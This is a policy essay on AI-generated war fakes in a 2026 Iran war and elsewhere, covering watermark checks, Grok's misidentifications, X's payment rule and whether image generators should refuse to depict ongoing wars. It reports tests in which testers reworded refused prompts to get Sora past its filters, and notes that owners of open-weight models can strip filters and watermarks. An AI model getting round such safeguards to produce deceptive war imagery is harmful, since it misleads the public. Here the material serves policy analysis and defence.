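A watermark check doesn't depend on how a picture looks, so it shouldn't get worse as generators improve. Google's SynthID watermark exposed several fakes in the Iran war, and OpenAI now puts SynthID in its images too.

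On 14 October 2026 an X user posted a "leaked photo" of Benjamin Netanyahu in front of a whiteboard with a plan that mentioned Spain. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows Netanyahu In Front Of Whiteboard Plan Involving "SPAIN"* (2026) reports that OpenAI's verification tool found a SynthID watermark in the picture and that a search of two news sites found no matching reports. In the same week, Full Fact's *Viral image of protesters waving Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower* (2026) debunked a widely shared picture of protesters with flags and fireworks, which had a SynthID watermark and several visible mistakes.

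These checks are much more convincing than a detector's percentage. Google's tool has also detected OpenAI's mark, as with the fake film crews in Gaza, so fact-checkers may not have to try every company's tool.

But the whiteboard picture had been on X for six days before Lead Stories published its article. The check presumably took minutes, and most of the delay was the wait for somebody to notice the picture and decide to look into it. A platform could avoid that wait by checking every picture at upload.

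Fact-checkers publish the cases in which a watermark check succeeds. A check would find nothing on a fake from a generator that doesn't add watermarks, and the fact-checker would have to look for visual errors such as misshapen hands instead. Published cases therefore can't show what share of war fakes carry a readable watermark. That share is the most useful number providers and fact-checkers could collect, because it would show how many fakes platforms could label automatically.

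### Asking a chatbot

Many people now ask a chatbot instead of waiting for a fact-checker. On X, they can ask Grok under a post and get a public answer.

In March 2026 Grok told users that real footage of the bombed school in Minab came from Pakistan or Afghanistan. It also mistook a 2024 missile strike on Beirut for a traditional festival in Spain, EDMO reports. Brookings describes Grok calling genuine videos of Netanyahu deepfakes, which fed the rumour that he was dead. Grok also told users that numerous AI fakes of the war were real, according to Arab News' *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* (2026). Indicator's *X and Trump admin decide fact-checking is good, actually* links to a BOOM article about Grok variously identifying one viral video as showing Iran, Pakistan and Kabul.

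Because the errors go in both directions, users can't correct for them with a rule such as trusting Grok only when it calls something fake. Tal Hagin, the investigator who found the original photograph of the man at Al Shifa Hospital, told PolitiFact that a chatbot's accuracy depends on how good and how recent its training data is, and on how a person words the question. Chatbots lack good, recent training data on breaking war news. Wording was a problem in the Netanyahu whiteboard post, which asked Grok to "explain" the plan in "this leaked photo" and so assumed that the photo was real.

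Google's reverse image search also produced inaccurate AI summaries of fabricated and misleading pictures from the war, according to a NewsGuard finding reported in *'Narrative war'* (Chopra, 2026). AFP exposed the picture of a child under the rubble in Gaza by looking for an earlier copy. Someone who tries the same method with Google's tool, which fact-checkers recommend, may get a wrong answer if they read only the summary.

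There is no error rate for Grok on war footage, because fact-checkers write about the answers that mislead people and nobody reports on the ones that were right. As a partial substitute, CONVEX found that Grok 4.1 Fast was right 66% of the time when classifying images as AI-generated or real from the image alone. People on X also give Grok the post's text, which could make its answers more or less accurate.

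Grok's mistakes can also get into Community Notes. Chrysidis and colleagues found that, among notes that mention a specific AI system, 47% of those about images and 39% of those about videos mention Grok. Some of these say that Grok made the picture, but many link to its replies as evidence. Raters can reject a note that relies on a bad answer, whereas Grok's replies appear before anyone checks them.

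### X's rule on payments

On 3 March 2026, four days into the Iran war, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced a rule on undisclosed AI videos of armed conflict. Creators who break it lose payments for 90 days, and permanently after a second offence. The rule allows the posts to stay up, as 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* (2026) explained.

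Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* called the rule notably narrow because it covers only creators in the payment programme. The rule also covers only videos, so it would not have applied to the fake satellite picture of the radar base or the AI image of the burning USS Abraham Lincoln, whoever posted them.

X said it would find offenders through Community Notes and through metadata that generators leave in files. Brookings points out that people can remove metadata and that notes rated Helpful are rare. This is less of a problem for catching creators who post many fakes, because they have many chances to be caught. If each video independently had a one in ten chance of getting a Helpful note, someone who posted twenty would have an 88% chance of getting at least one.

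Suspension is a small loss for someone using a stolen account, however. The day after the announcement, Bier wrote that X had found a man in Pakistan running 31 accounts that posted AI war videos. According to The Express Tribune's *X suspends revenue sharing for undisclosed AI war videos*, he said that all of them were hacked and that their usernames had changed on 27 February to "Iran War Monitor" or something similar. X says it took action against these accounts, but this is evidence of a separate effort against hacked accounts, not of the rule's effect on ordinary creators.

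The early signs were poor. About two weeks after the war began, Joe Bodnar of ISD told AFP that his feeds were "still flooded" with AI content about it and that creators did not seem deterred. He pointed to an AI clip of a "nuclear-capable" Iranian strike on Israel, posted by an account eligible for payments, that had more views than Bier's announcement. The businessman Grant Cardone ignored Bier's invitation to label an AI video of the Burj Khalifa on fire. The post stayed online and passed 2 million views.

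These are impressions and single cases from the first two weeks, when the first 90-day suspensions had barely started. X didn't answer when AFP asked how many accounts it had stopped paying. Anyone could have estimated the rule's effect from that number and the views of AI war videos from paid and unpaid accounts before and after 3 March, but only X has the payment data.

The rule could not have affected people who post for reasons other than money. Arab News cites a Tech Transparency Project report that found more than two dozen premium accounts belonging to Iranian officials and state-controlled outlets. These accounts pay X for premium status and would presumably keep posting propaganda without a share of its advertising revenue.

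X then closed the payment programme itself. Creators stopped earning under it on 7 September 2026, as Moon (2026) had reported in advance in *X is replacing revenue sharing with a new original content rewards program*. Its replacement, Original Content Rewards, pays for original reporting, commentary, videos and pictures. According to Pavithran, in *New rules revealed*, X's head of creators said the old programme had rewarded people for reusing other people's posts.

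Applicants to the new programme must follow X's monetisation rules, but it is unclear whether the 90-day suspension, which X wrote for the old programme, still applies. The new programme should make it less profitable to repost someone else's fake, and many of the war clips spread through such reposts. But payments still depend on how many verified users see a post, and a person who generates a fake missile strike could argue that it is original.

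## Should image generators refuse to depict ongoing wars?

None of the leading image generators has a published rule against depicting an ongoing war. Their providers restrict violence and deception instead. These restrictions miss many fakes of recent wars, because many contained no blood and some of the people who made them disclosed that they had used AI.

### What the providers forbid now

Midjourney has some of the strictest wording on violence. Its *Community Guidelines* ban gore, and the definition includes "images of shooting or bombing someone". That rules out many battle scenes, but perhaps not a bombed building with nobody in it. Under Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, Gemini should not depict "sensational, shocking, or gratuitous violence", real or fictional, though Google takes educational, documentary and artistic purposes into account. Adobe (2026) tells people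 who use its generators not to glorify graphic violence. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using the company's services for "terrorism or violence", a rule more about what customers do than what pictures show.

The providers also forbid deception. OpenAI bans deceit and impersonation, Midjourney bans images meant to spread misinformation, and Adobe bans deceptive content that could lead to real harm. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars passing off AI content as purely human work in order to deceive. SpaceXSI (2026), the company behind Grok, formerly called xAI, bars users from fabricating evidence. Kling AI (2026), a Chinese video generator, has the broadest wording. It forbids false information that is made up, exaggerated or taken out of context, and posing as official media to publish misleading claims that could cause panic.

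Rules against deception are hard to apply when someone requests a picture, because the provider sees the request but not the caption the picture will later carry. The clip of missiles hitting Tel Aviv in 2026 was first posted on Instagram with a disclaimer that it was made with AI for entertainment. The person who posted it had deceived nobody, and those who later presented it as news did not need an account with the generator.

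Google comes closest to having a rule about current wars. It says Gemini should not produce incorrect information that endangers people, such as "inaccurate news about ongoing violence". That would clearly cover a fake evacuation order, but probably not the picture of the Rawalpindi cricket stadium in ruins, which put nobody in obvious physical danger.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a document about the safety of its image generator, warns that greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes, including sensitive imagery of real places and events. It states that such images break OpenAI's usage policies, but a customer would not learn this from reading the policies, which don't mention places or events.

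Dreamina, an image and video tool from ByteDance, bans the depiction of firearms and explosive weapons, with exceptions such as museum pieces and military parades. Taken literally, this rules out most pictures of fighting. But ByteDance reserves the right to allow satire, fiction, documentary work and newsworthy content, and the ban doesn't cover pictures without weapons, such as a flooded camp or a wrecked stadium.

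### The Gaza pictures on Adobe Stock

Adobe once wrote a rule about real news events, after selling AI-generated pictures of a war. Its library, Adobe Stock, lets contributors sell pictures to publishers and advertisers, and from late 2022 it accepted AI-generated ones if contributors labelled them. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, contributors uploaded invented scenes of explosions and rubble in Gaza. That November, the Australian news site Crikey reported that Adobe was selling such pictures and that websites had published one of them without mentioning AI.

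The contributors had followed the rules. The label appeared in the library but disappeared when a buyer downloaded the picture and wrote a new caption. Adobe then stopped contributors from giving AI pictures titles that imply they show a real news event.

This was a modest change. An editor searching for photographs of Gaza should now be less likely to pick an AI picture by mistake, but a careless or dishonest buyer can still caption a generic picture of an explosion "Gaza". The change cost artists very little, because they could go on selling the same pictures under other titles. Adobe's current rules for its own generators also forbid people to remove Content Credentials, its name for the C2PA metadata that records where a picture came from.

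### What generators make on request

*Generic visuality of war?* seems to be the only published test that asked generators for pictures of an ongoing war. Its prompts requested a "professional photo" of each of 41 Ukrainian towns being attacked, occupied or liberated by either Russia or NATO, for a total of 246 combinations. The NATO scenarios were fictional, since NATO has not attacked or occupied any Ukrainian town, though Russian propaganda portrays it as a party to the war.

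Midjourney produced a picture for every prompt, while Kandinsky, a generator from the majority state-owned Russian bank Sber, produced one for 51%. The tests were run in March 2024, so the results apply to old versions of both tools.

Other tests, using political images, suggest that filters can block harmless pictures and let damaging ones through. According to GZERO Media, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, got popular generators to make election disinformation in 41% of its attempts in 2024, including 65% of its attempts with Midjourney. When GZERO itself asked for a picture of Joe Biden and Donald Trump shaking hands, a filter blocked the request.

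NewsGuard's *OpenAI’s Sora* describes a test of OpenAI's video generator with 20 false claims. Sora made videos for 11 of them at the first attempt. When it refused, the testers reworded the request up to twice, which raised the total to 16. People who make fakes for money or a cause have a reason to keep trying, and they can often get past a filter that way.

Newer tools have not done clearly better. NewsGuard also got Google's Nano Banana Pro to make photorealistic pictures of Fox News and CNN broadcasts reporting things that neither channel had reported. In October 2026 it tested OpenAI's new image generator on false claims about candidates in the American midterm elections. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that the generator produced images relaying the claims 80% of the time. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing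 than Ever*, published that month, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated tests they had run on six image generators in the spring and found real safety improvements at only one company.

OpenAI's own figures look far better. When it tested its main model with prompts it had written to produce forbidden images, the system showed the user a forbidden image about 1.1% of the time. For violence and gore, the figure was 0.6%.

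These numbers can be compatible with NewsGuard's 80% because OpenAI counted violations of its own policy in nine categories, such as sexual content, hate and extremism. None covers fake news pictures as such. If someone asks for a burning skyscraper in Dubai and gets a realistic, bloodless picture, an evaluator checking for gore would have no reason to mark it as unsafe. OpenAI's test is good evidence that its filters catch what they are designed to catch, but we can learn very little from it about fake images of a war.

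### Models that nobody supervises

OpenAI describes its safeguards as layers around the image model. A language model checks the request before generation starts, and another model examines any picture the user uploads and the finished image. All of this runs on OpenAI's computers, so the company can add a rule about wars at any time.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. People who run their own copy can leave out any filter. The developer can train the model to avoid certain subjects, but owners of copies can undo some of that with further training. Nobody can recall downloaded copies. A rule could still bind companies that offer open-weight models as an online service, and many people will prefer such a service to setting up a model at home.

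A ban could still be useful, because people evidently use the big companies' tools to make war fakes. Google's watermark turned up in many fakes of the 2026 Iran war, and fact-checkers found that Sora had made many of the fake videos of Ukrainian soldiers weeping or surrendering. But fakes from those tools are the easiest to trace, since they often carry a watermark, so they probably make up a smaller share of all AI fakes than of those that fact-checkers can trace to a tool.

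### What happened when Sora closed

OpenAI shut the Sora app in April 2026, which provides a rough natural experiment. If AI fakes became rarer afterward, that would suggest that people who had used Sora did not simply switch to another tool.

EDMO's *Orbán's Fall Sends Shockwaves in Disinformation's European Ecosystem* (2026) reports that AI's share of European fact-checks fell from 20% in March to 14% in April. EDMO suggested two possible reasons, the end of Sora and the lack of a big new crisis. Articles about the Iran war also fell, from 39% of the total to 11%.

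The fading of the war can account for the entire fall. Suppose that AI content featured in a share *a* of the articles about the Iran war and in a share *b* of all other articles, and that neither share changed between the two months. The totals then give two equations:

March: 665*a* + 1,025*b* = 338

April: 174*a* + 1,470*b* = 236

The solution is *a* = 32% and *b* = 12%. Two equations of this kind nearly always have a solution, but it could easily have been absurd. These values are plausible, and 32% is within the quarter-to-a-third range suggested by other months' figures for war articles. Sora's closure is therefore not needed to explain what happened in April.

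Based on the same two shares, AI would be expected to feature in about 13% of the articles in May, June and September, when few articles were about Iran. The actual figures were about 11%, 15% and 15%. If the closure had caused a lasting drop, all three should have been below 13%. The craze for AI videos of women at the World Cup could still have hidden an effect in June.

The figures from before the closure don't support the theory either. AI's share was 14% in November 2025, when the app was running, the same as in April. EDMO reports that it had already reached 20% in January 2026, before the Iran war, during the crises over Venezuela and Greenland. It was 17% in February. The share seems to rise and fall with the news.

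The timing also weakens the comparison. OpenAI closed the app during April, so people could still make videos with it for part of the month, and clips made earlier kept circulating. Developers also kept their access to the model, and some of that summer's fake flag-raisings apparently came from Sora.

The closure of the Sora app was an imperfect test of a ban because it stopped every request made through the app, including harmless ones, and affected only one company. Google's Veo and ByteDance's Seedance stayed open, so we can learn little from it about what would happen if all the big providers refused at once. A better test would have counted the debunked fakes from each tool every week. If fakes from Veo and Seedance had risen by as much as those from Sora fell, that would have shown that people had switched.

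### How many fakes could a ban prevent?

A ban can only prevent fakes that people would have made with AI, using a tool whose provider applies the ban, after a request that the provider recognises and refuses. It prevents nothing if the person then uses another generator or an old clip to tell the same lie. Multiplying these together gives:

share of fakes prevented = AI's share × share made with complying tools × share refused × share not replaced

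This table applies the calculation to 1,000 false pictures and videos of a war, once under moderate assumptions and once under assumptions that strongly favor a ban.

| Step | Middling | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| False pictures and videos of the war | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Made with AI | 30%, leaving 300 | 50%, leaving 500 |
| Made with a complying tool (assumed) | 60%, leaving 180 | 90%, leaving 450 |
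| Refused (assumed) | 50%, leaving 90 | 90%, leaving 405 |
| Not replaced by another fake (assumed) | 40%, leaving 36 | 70%, leaving about 280 |

A ban would prevent 28% of the fakes under the generous assumptions, which is a reasonable upper bound, and less than 4% under the moderate ones. Even a ban that worked perfectly could not prevent more than the share of fakes made with AI.

AI's share is the only one of these numbers with much evidence behind it. The 30% comes from the estimate for European fact-checks of the Iran war in March 2026, and the 50% from The Quint's report that nearly half of the claims it checked used AI visuals. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) puts AI content at nearly a quarter of everything the British charity now checks, across all subjects. AI's share of BOOM's checks on the Gaza war in October 2023 was about 3%, and at that share the same middling ban would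 have prevented about four in every 1,000 fakes.

Refusal rates in the Sora test ranged from 20% to 45%, but the test covered false claims in general. A filter that only has to recognise a particular war might do better when the request names a place. It would do worse with a request like the one behind the Tel Aviv clip, which asked for air strikes on high-rise buildings and could have come from a film student.

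The last assumption matters a great deal, and hardly anyone has studied it. If the complying providers in the middling case refused every request, the number prevented would rise only from 36 to 72, because most people would find a substitute.

The result changes a little if we count views instead of fakes. In the study by Drolsbach and colleagues, misleading AI posts on X averaged about 40% more views than others. If AI fakes had that advantage, the 36 fakes in the middling case would account for about 4.5% of the views.

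Averages may also hide the fakes that make the best case for a ban, those that older footage could not have replaced. No old footage showed the Rawalpindi stadium in ruins, and the fake picture of it got 9.6 million views in a single post. The fake radar picture of 2026 is similar, because it had to match a real base. A ban on depicting ongoing wars would have covered both, and anyone refused would have needed another generator or some skill with editing software. Such fakes are probably a minority, but some of them spread furthest.

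### What refusing would cost

A ban would stop pictures that harm nobody. Zila AbKa labelled her "All Eyes on Rafah" image as AI, and the slogan spelled out in tents hardly looked like a news photograph. Satirists now use generators to draw generals and presidents during wars. A provider could exempt satire, art and openly labelled illustration, as Google and ByteDance reserve the right to do. But anybody can claim to be a satirist, and pictures lose their labels when people repost them, so wide exemptions would bring back many of the fakes.

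A ban would also make it harder for witnesses to testify. In the 2026 war, Iran forbade people to film strikes and cut off the international internet. Someone who saw a strike, or who came out of a prison, may have no photograph of what happened, but could use an honestly labelled generated picture to show what they remember. Without one, they could still write their account down or ask an artist to draw it, but their testimony would be less vivid. Allowing such pictures also carries a risk, since deniers used an AI image of a bloodied schoolbag to cast doubt on the real deaths at Minab.

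Image generators can misrepresent wars. When researchers asked Midjourney for pictures of Mariupol and Popasna under Russian occupation, it mostly produced attractive, intact towns with Orthodox churches, although Russia had devastated both places. Some of its pictures put snow-capped mountains in southern Ukraine, which has none. Neither Midjourney nor Kandinsky showed many people, and almost none of their pictures showed the dead or wounded. A ban would therefore deprive the public of fewer truthful images than people might expect, though it could still hinder artists and satirists, who do not always need accuracy.

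The study gives more cause for worry about who would choose the wars on the list. Kandinsky refused any prompt that contained the word "Ukraine", so the researchers had to drop a planned set of prompts about Ukrainian forces. It also refused some prompts about towns that Russia had "liberated", the Kremlin's word, so the filter wasn't simply tuned to produce propaganda. But it refused every prompt about a Russian attack on a town, while it made some pictures of the imaginary NATO attacks, including the bombing of Kyiv. The researchers warn that governments or companies could use selective refusals to make their own war crimes harder to visualise.

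This was one Russian tool in 2024, and an American or European company might be more even-handed. It would still have to decide what counts as a war and when one is over. The Iran war paused with a ceasefire on 8 April 2026 and resumed on 8 July. A company that lifted its ban in April would have had to restore it within hours of the fighting resuming, when demand for fakes was likely to jump. Sudan's civil war gets much less attention, and a company might never ban images of it.

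The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* quotes Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour at OpenAI, arguing that AI lab employees should not decide what people may make. Her argument has some force for wars, since a company's home government may be a party to the conflict. But OpenAI already makes such choices when it bans political campaigning, so it can hardly object in principle to setting limits.

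### Narrower rules

A provider could refuse some kinds of war images without refusing all of them. The most workable rules depend on what the provider can see at the time of the request, rather than on the customer's intentions.

Image generators could refuse realistic edits that add destruction or soldiers to a picture of a real place. Somebody made the fake radar picture by using a Google tool to add damage to a Google Earth capture. The fake flag-raisings in Ukraine were real footage of villages with soldiers added. In both cases the user had to supply the genuine picture, so the provider could have inspected it. OpenAI says it already examines uploaded images together with the written request to look for malicious edits. Film-makers and town planners sometimes have good reasons to picture a damaged street, but they could apply for an exemption.

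Such a rule would affect only a few fakes, including the flag-raisings, which seem to have mattered most to armies. But ISW expects the Russian bloggers to switch to Chinese tools, and a rule that only American companies follow would probably make them switch sooner.

Another narrow rule would forbid realistic pictures of identifiable people in invented events. It would have applied to the fake confession by Pakistan's military spokesman and the fake pictures of Ali Khamenei's body. OpenAI already forbids using a person's likeness without consent where it could confuse people about what is authentic, and Dreamina bans all images of political figures. Such rules are hard to enforce, though. Sora was supposed to require consent, but videos that a detection company traced to it still showed Aleksei Gubanov's face on weeping Ukrainian soldiers.

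Providers could also refuse to imitate the logos and screen layouts of real news channels. Most of the videos NewsGuard got from Sora looked like news broadcasts, and Nano Banana Pro reproduced the look of Fox News and CNN. Apart from satirists, this would hinder legitimate users little.

None of these rules would have stopped the images of the child under the rubble, the sobbing conscript with a stranger's face, or the unnamed burning tower. A complete ban might have stopped some of them, but only if the generator had recognised that they depicted a particular war, and an invented child under concrete could just as easily be an earthquake victim.

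### Marking instead of refusing

Provenance marking lets people make whatever images they like and records that AI generated them. OpenAI now adds both C2PA metadata and Google's SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT and its API, so that if one is lost, the other can still identify the image as AI-generated. The company acknowledges that no single method is enough.

Visible marks are weaker. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, many Sora videos carried a moving watermark with their creator's name, as well as invisible signals. NewsGuard found that the watermark was easy to remove, and the video of the crying Ukrainian soldier circulated without it. Adobe, Kling AI and SpaceXSI forbid people to remove such marks, but this has little force against someone who downloads a clip from TikTok and never agreed to their terms.

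Marking images should push fewer people towards other tools than refusing to make them does. Someone who posts AI art for fun loses nothing when the file carries a hidden watermark, and several fake war images started with such people. A determined propagandist would still look for a generator that adds no mark.

In the middle case above, complying tools made 180 of the 1,000 fakes. If the mark survived in 80% of those, and platforms checked every upload and labeled what they found, they would label 144 fakes. By this rough comparison, that is four times as many as the 36 that a ban would prevent.

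A labelled fake can still fool people. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, AI labels reduced the share of people who accepted false claims with AI pictures from 17.9% to 15.1%, or by about a sixth. If labels on war fakes worked equally well, labelling 144 of them would protect about as many viewers as removing 23. Labelling would then prevent somewhat fewer false beliefs than a ban, though the assumptions are too rough to give the difference much weight, and it would still allow satire, art and testimony. The comparison also leaves out that labels make miscaptioned photographs more credible, which could cancel the gain.

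Besides labelling images, platforms could use a mark to slow the spread of an undisclosed war fake or to withhold payment from whoever posted it. They would need to take care with real photographs that had been sharpened with AI. Labelling the picture of the American pilot in Kuwait simply as "AI-generated", for example, would have given an argument to people who deny the event.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable form, as far as this is technically feasible. The Act does not forbid depicting wars. The law set a start date of 2 August 2026 for marking, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market some extra months. People who publish deepfakes must disclose that they are artificial, with lighter requirements for evidently artistic or satirical work.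 The marking rule also covers open-weight models, but someone who runs a copy at home can leave out the marking step, just as they can leave out a filter.

The Act's marking duty falls on the companies that make generators, not on the platforms that would have to display the marks. Meta is both, so it could check its own images without waiting for another company. But the Oversight Board was concerned by reports that Meta applied the C2PA standard inconsistently even to images from its own AI tools, so that only some were properly labelled. After the Board's ruling, Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS called provenance, consistent labelling and investment in detection "baseline obligations".
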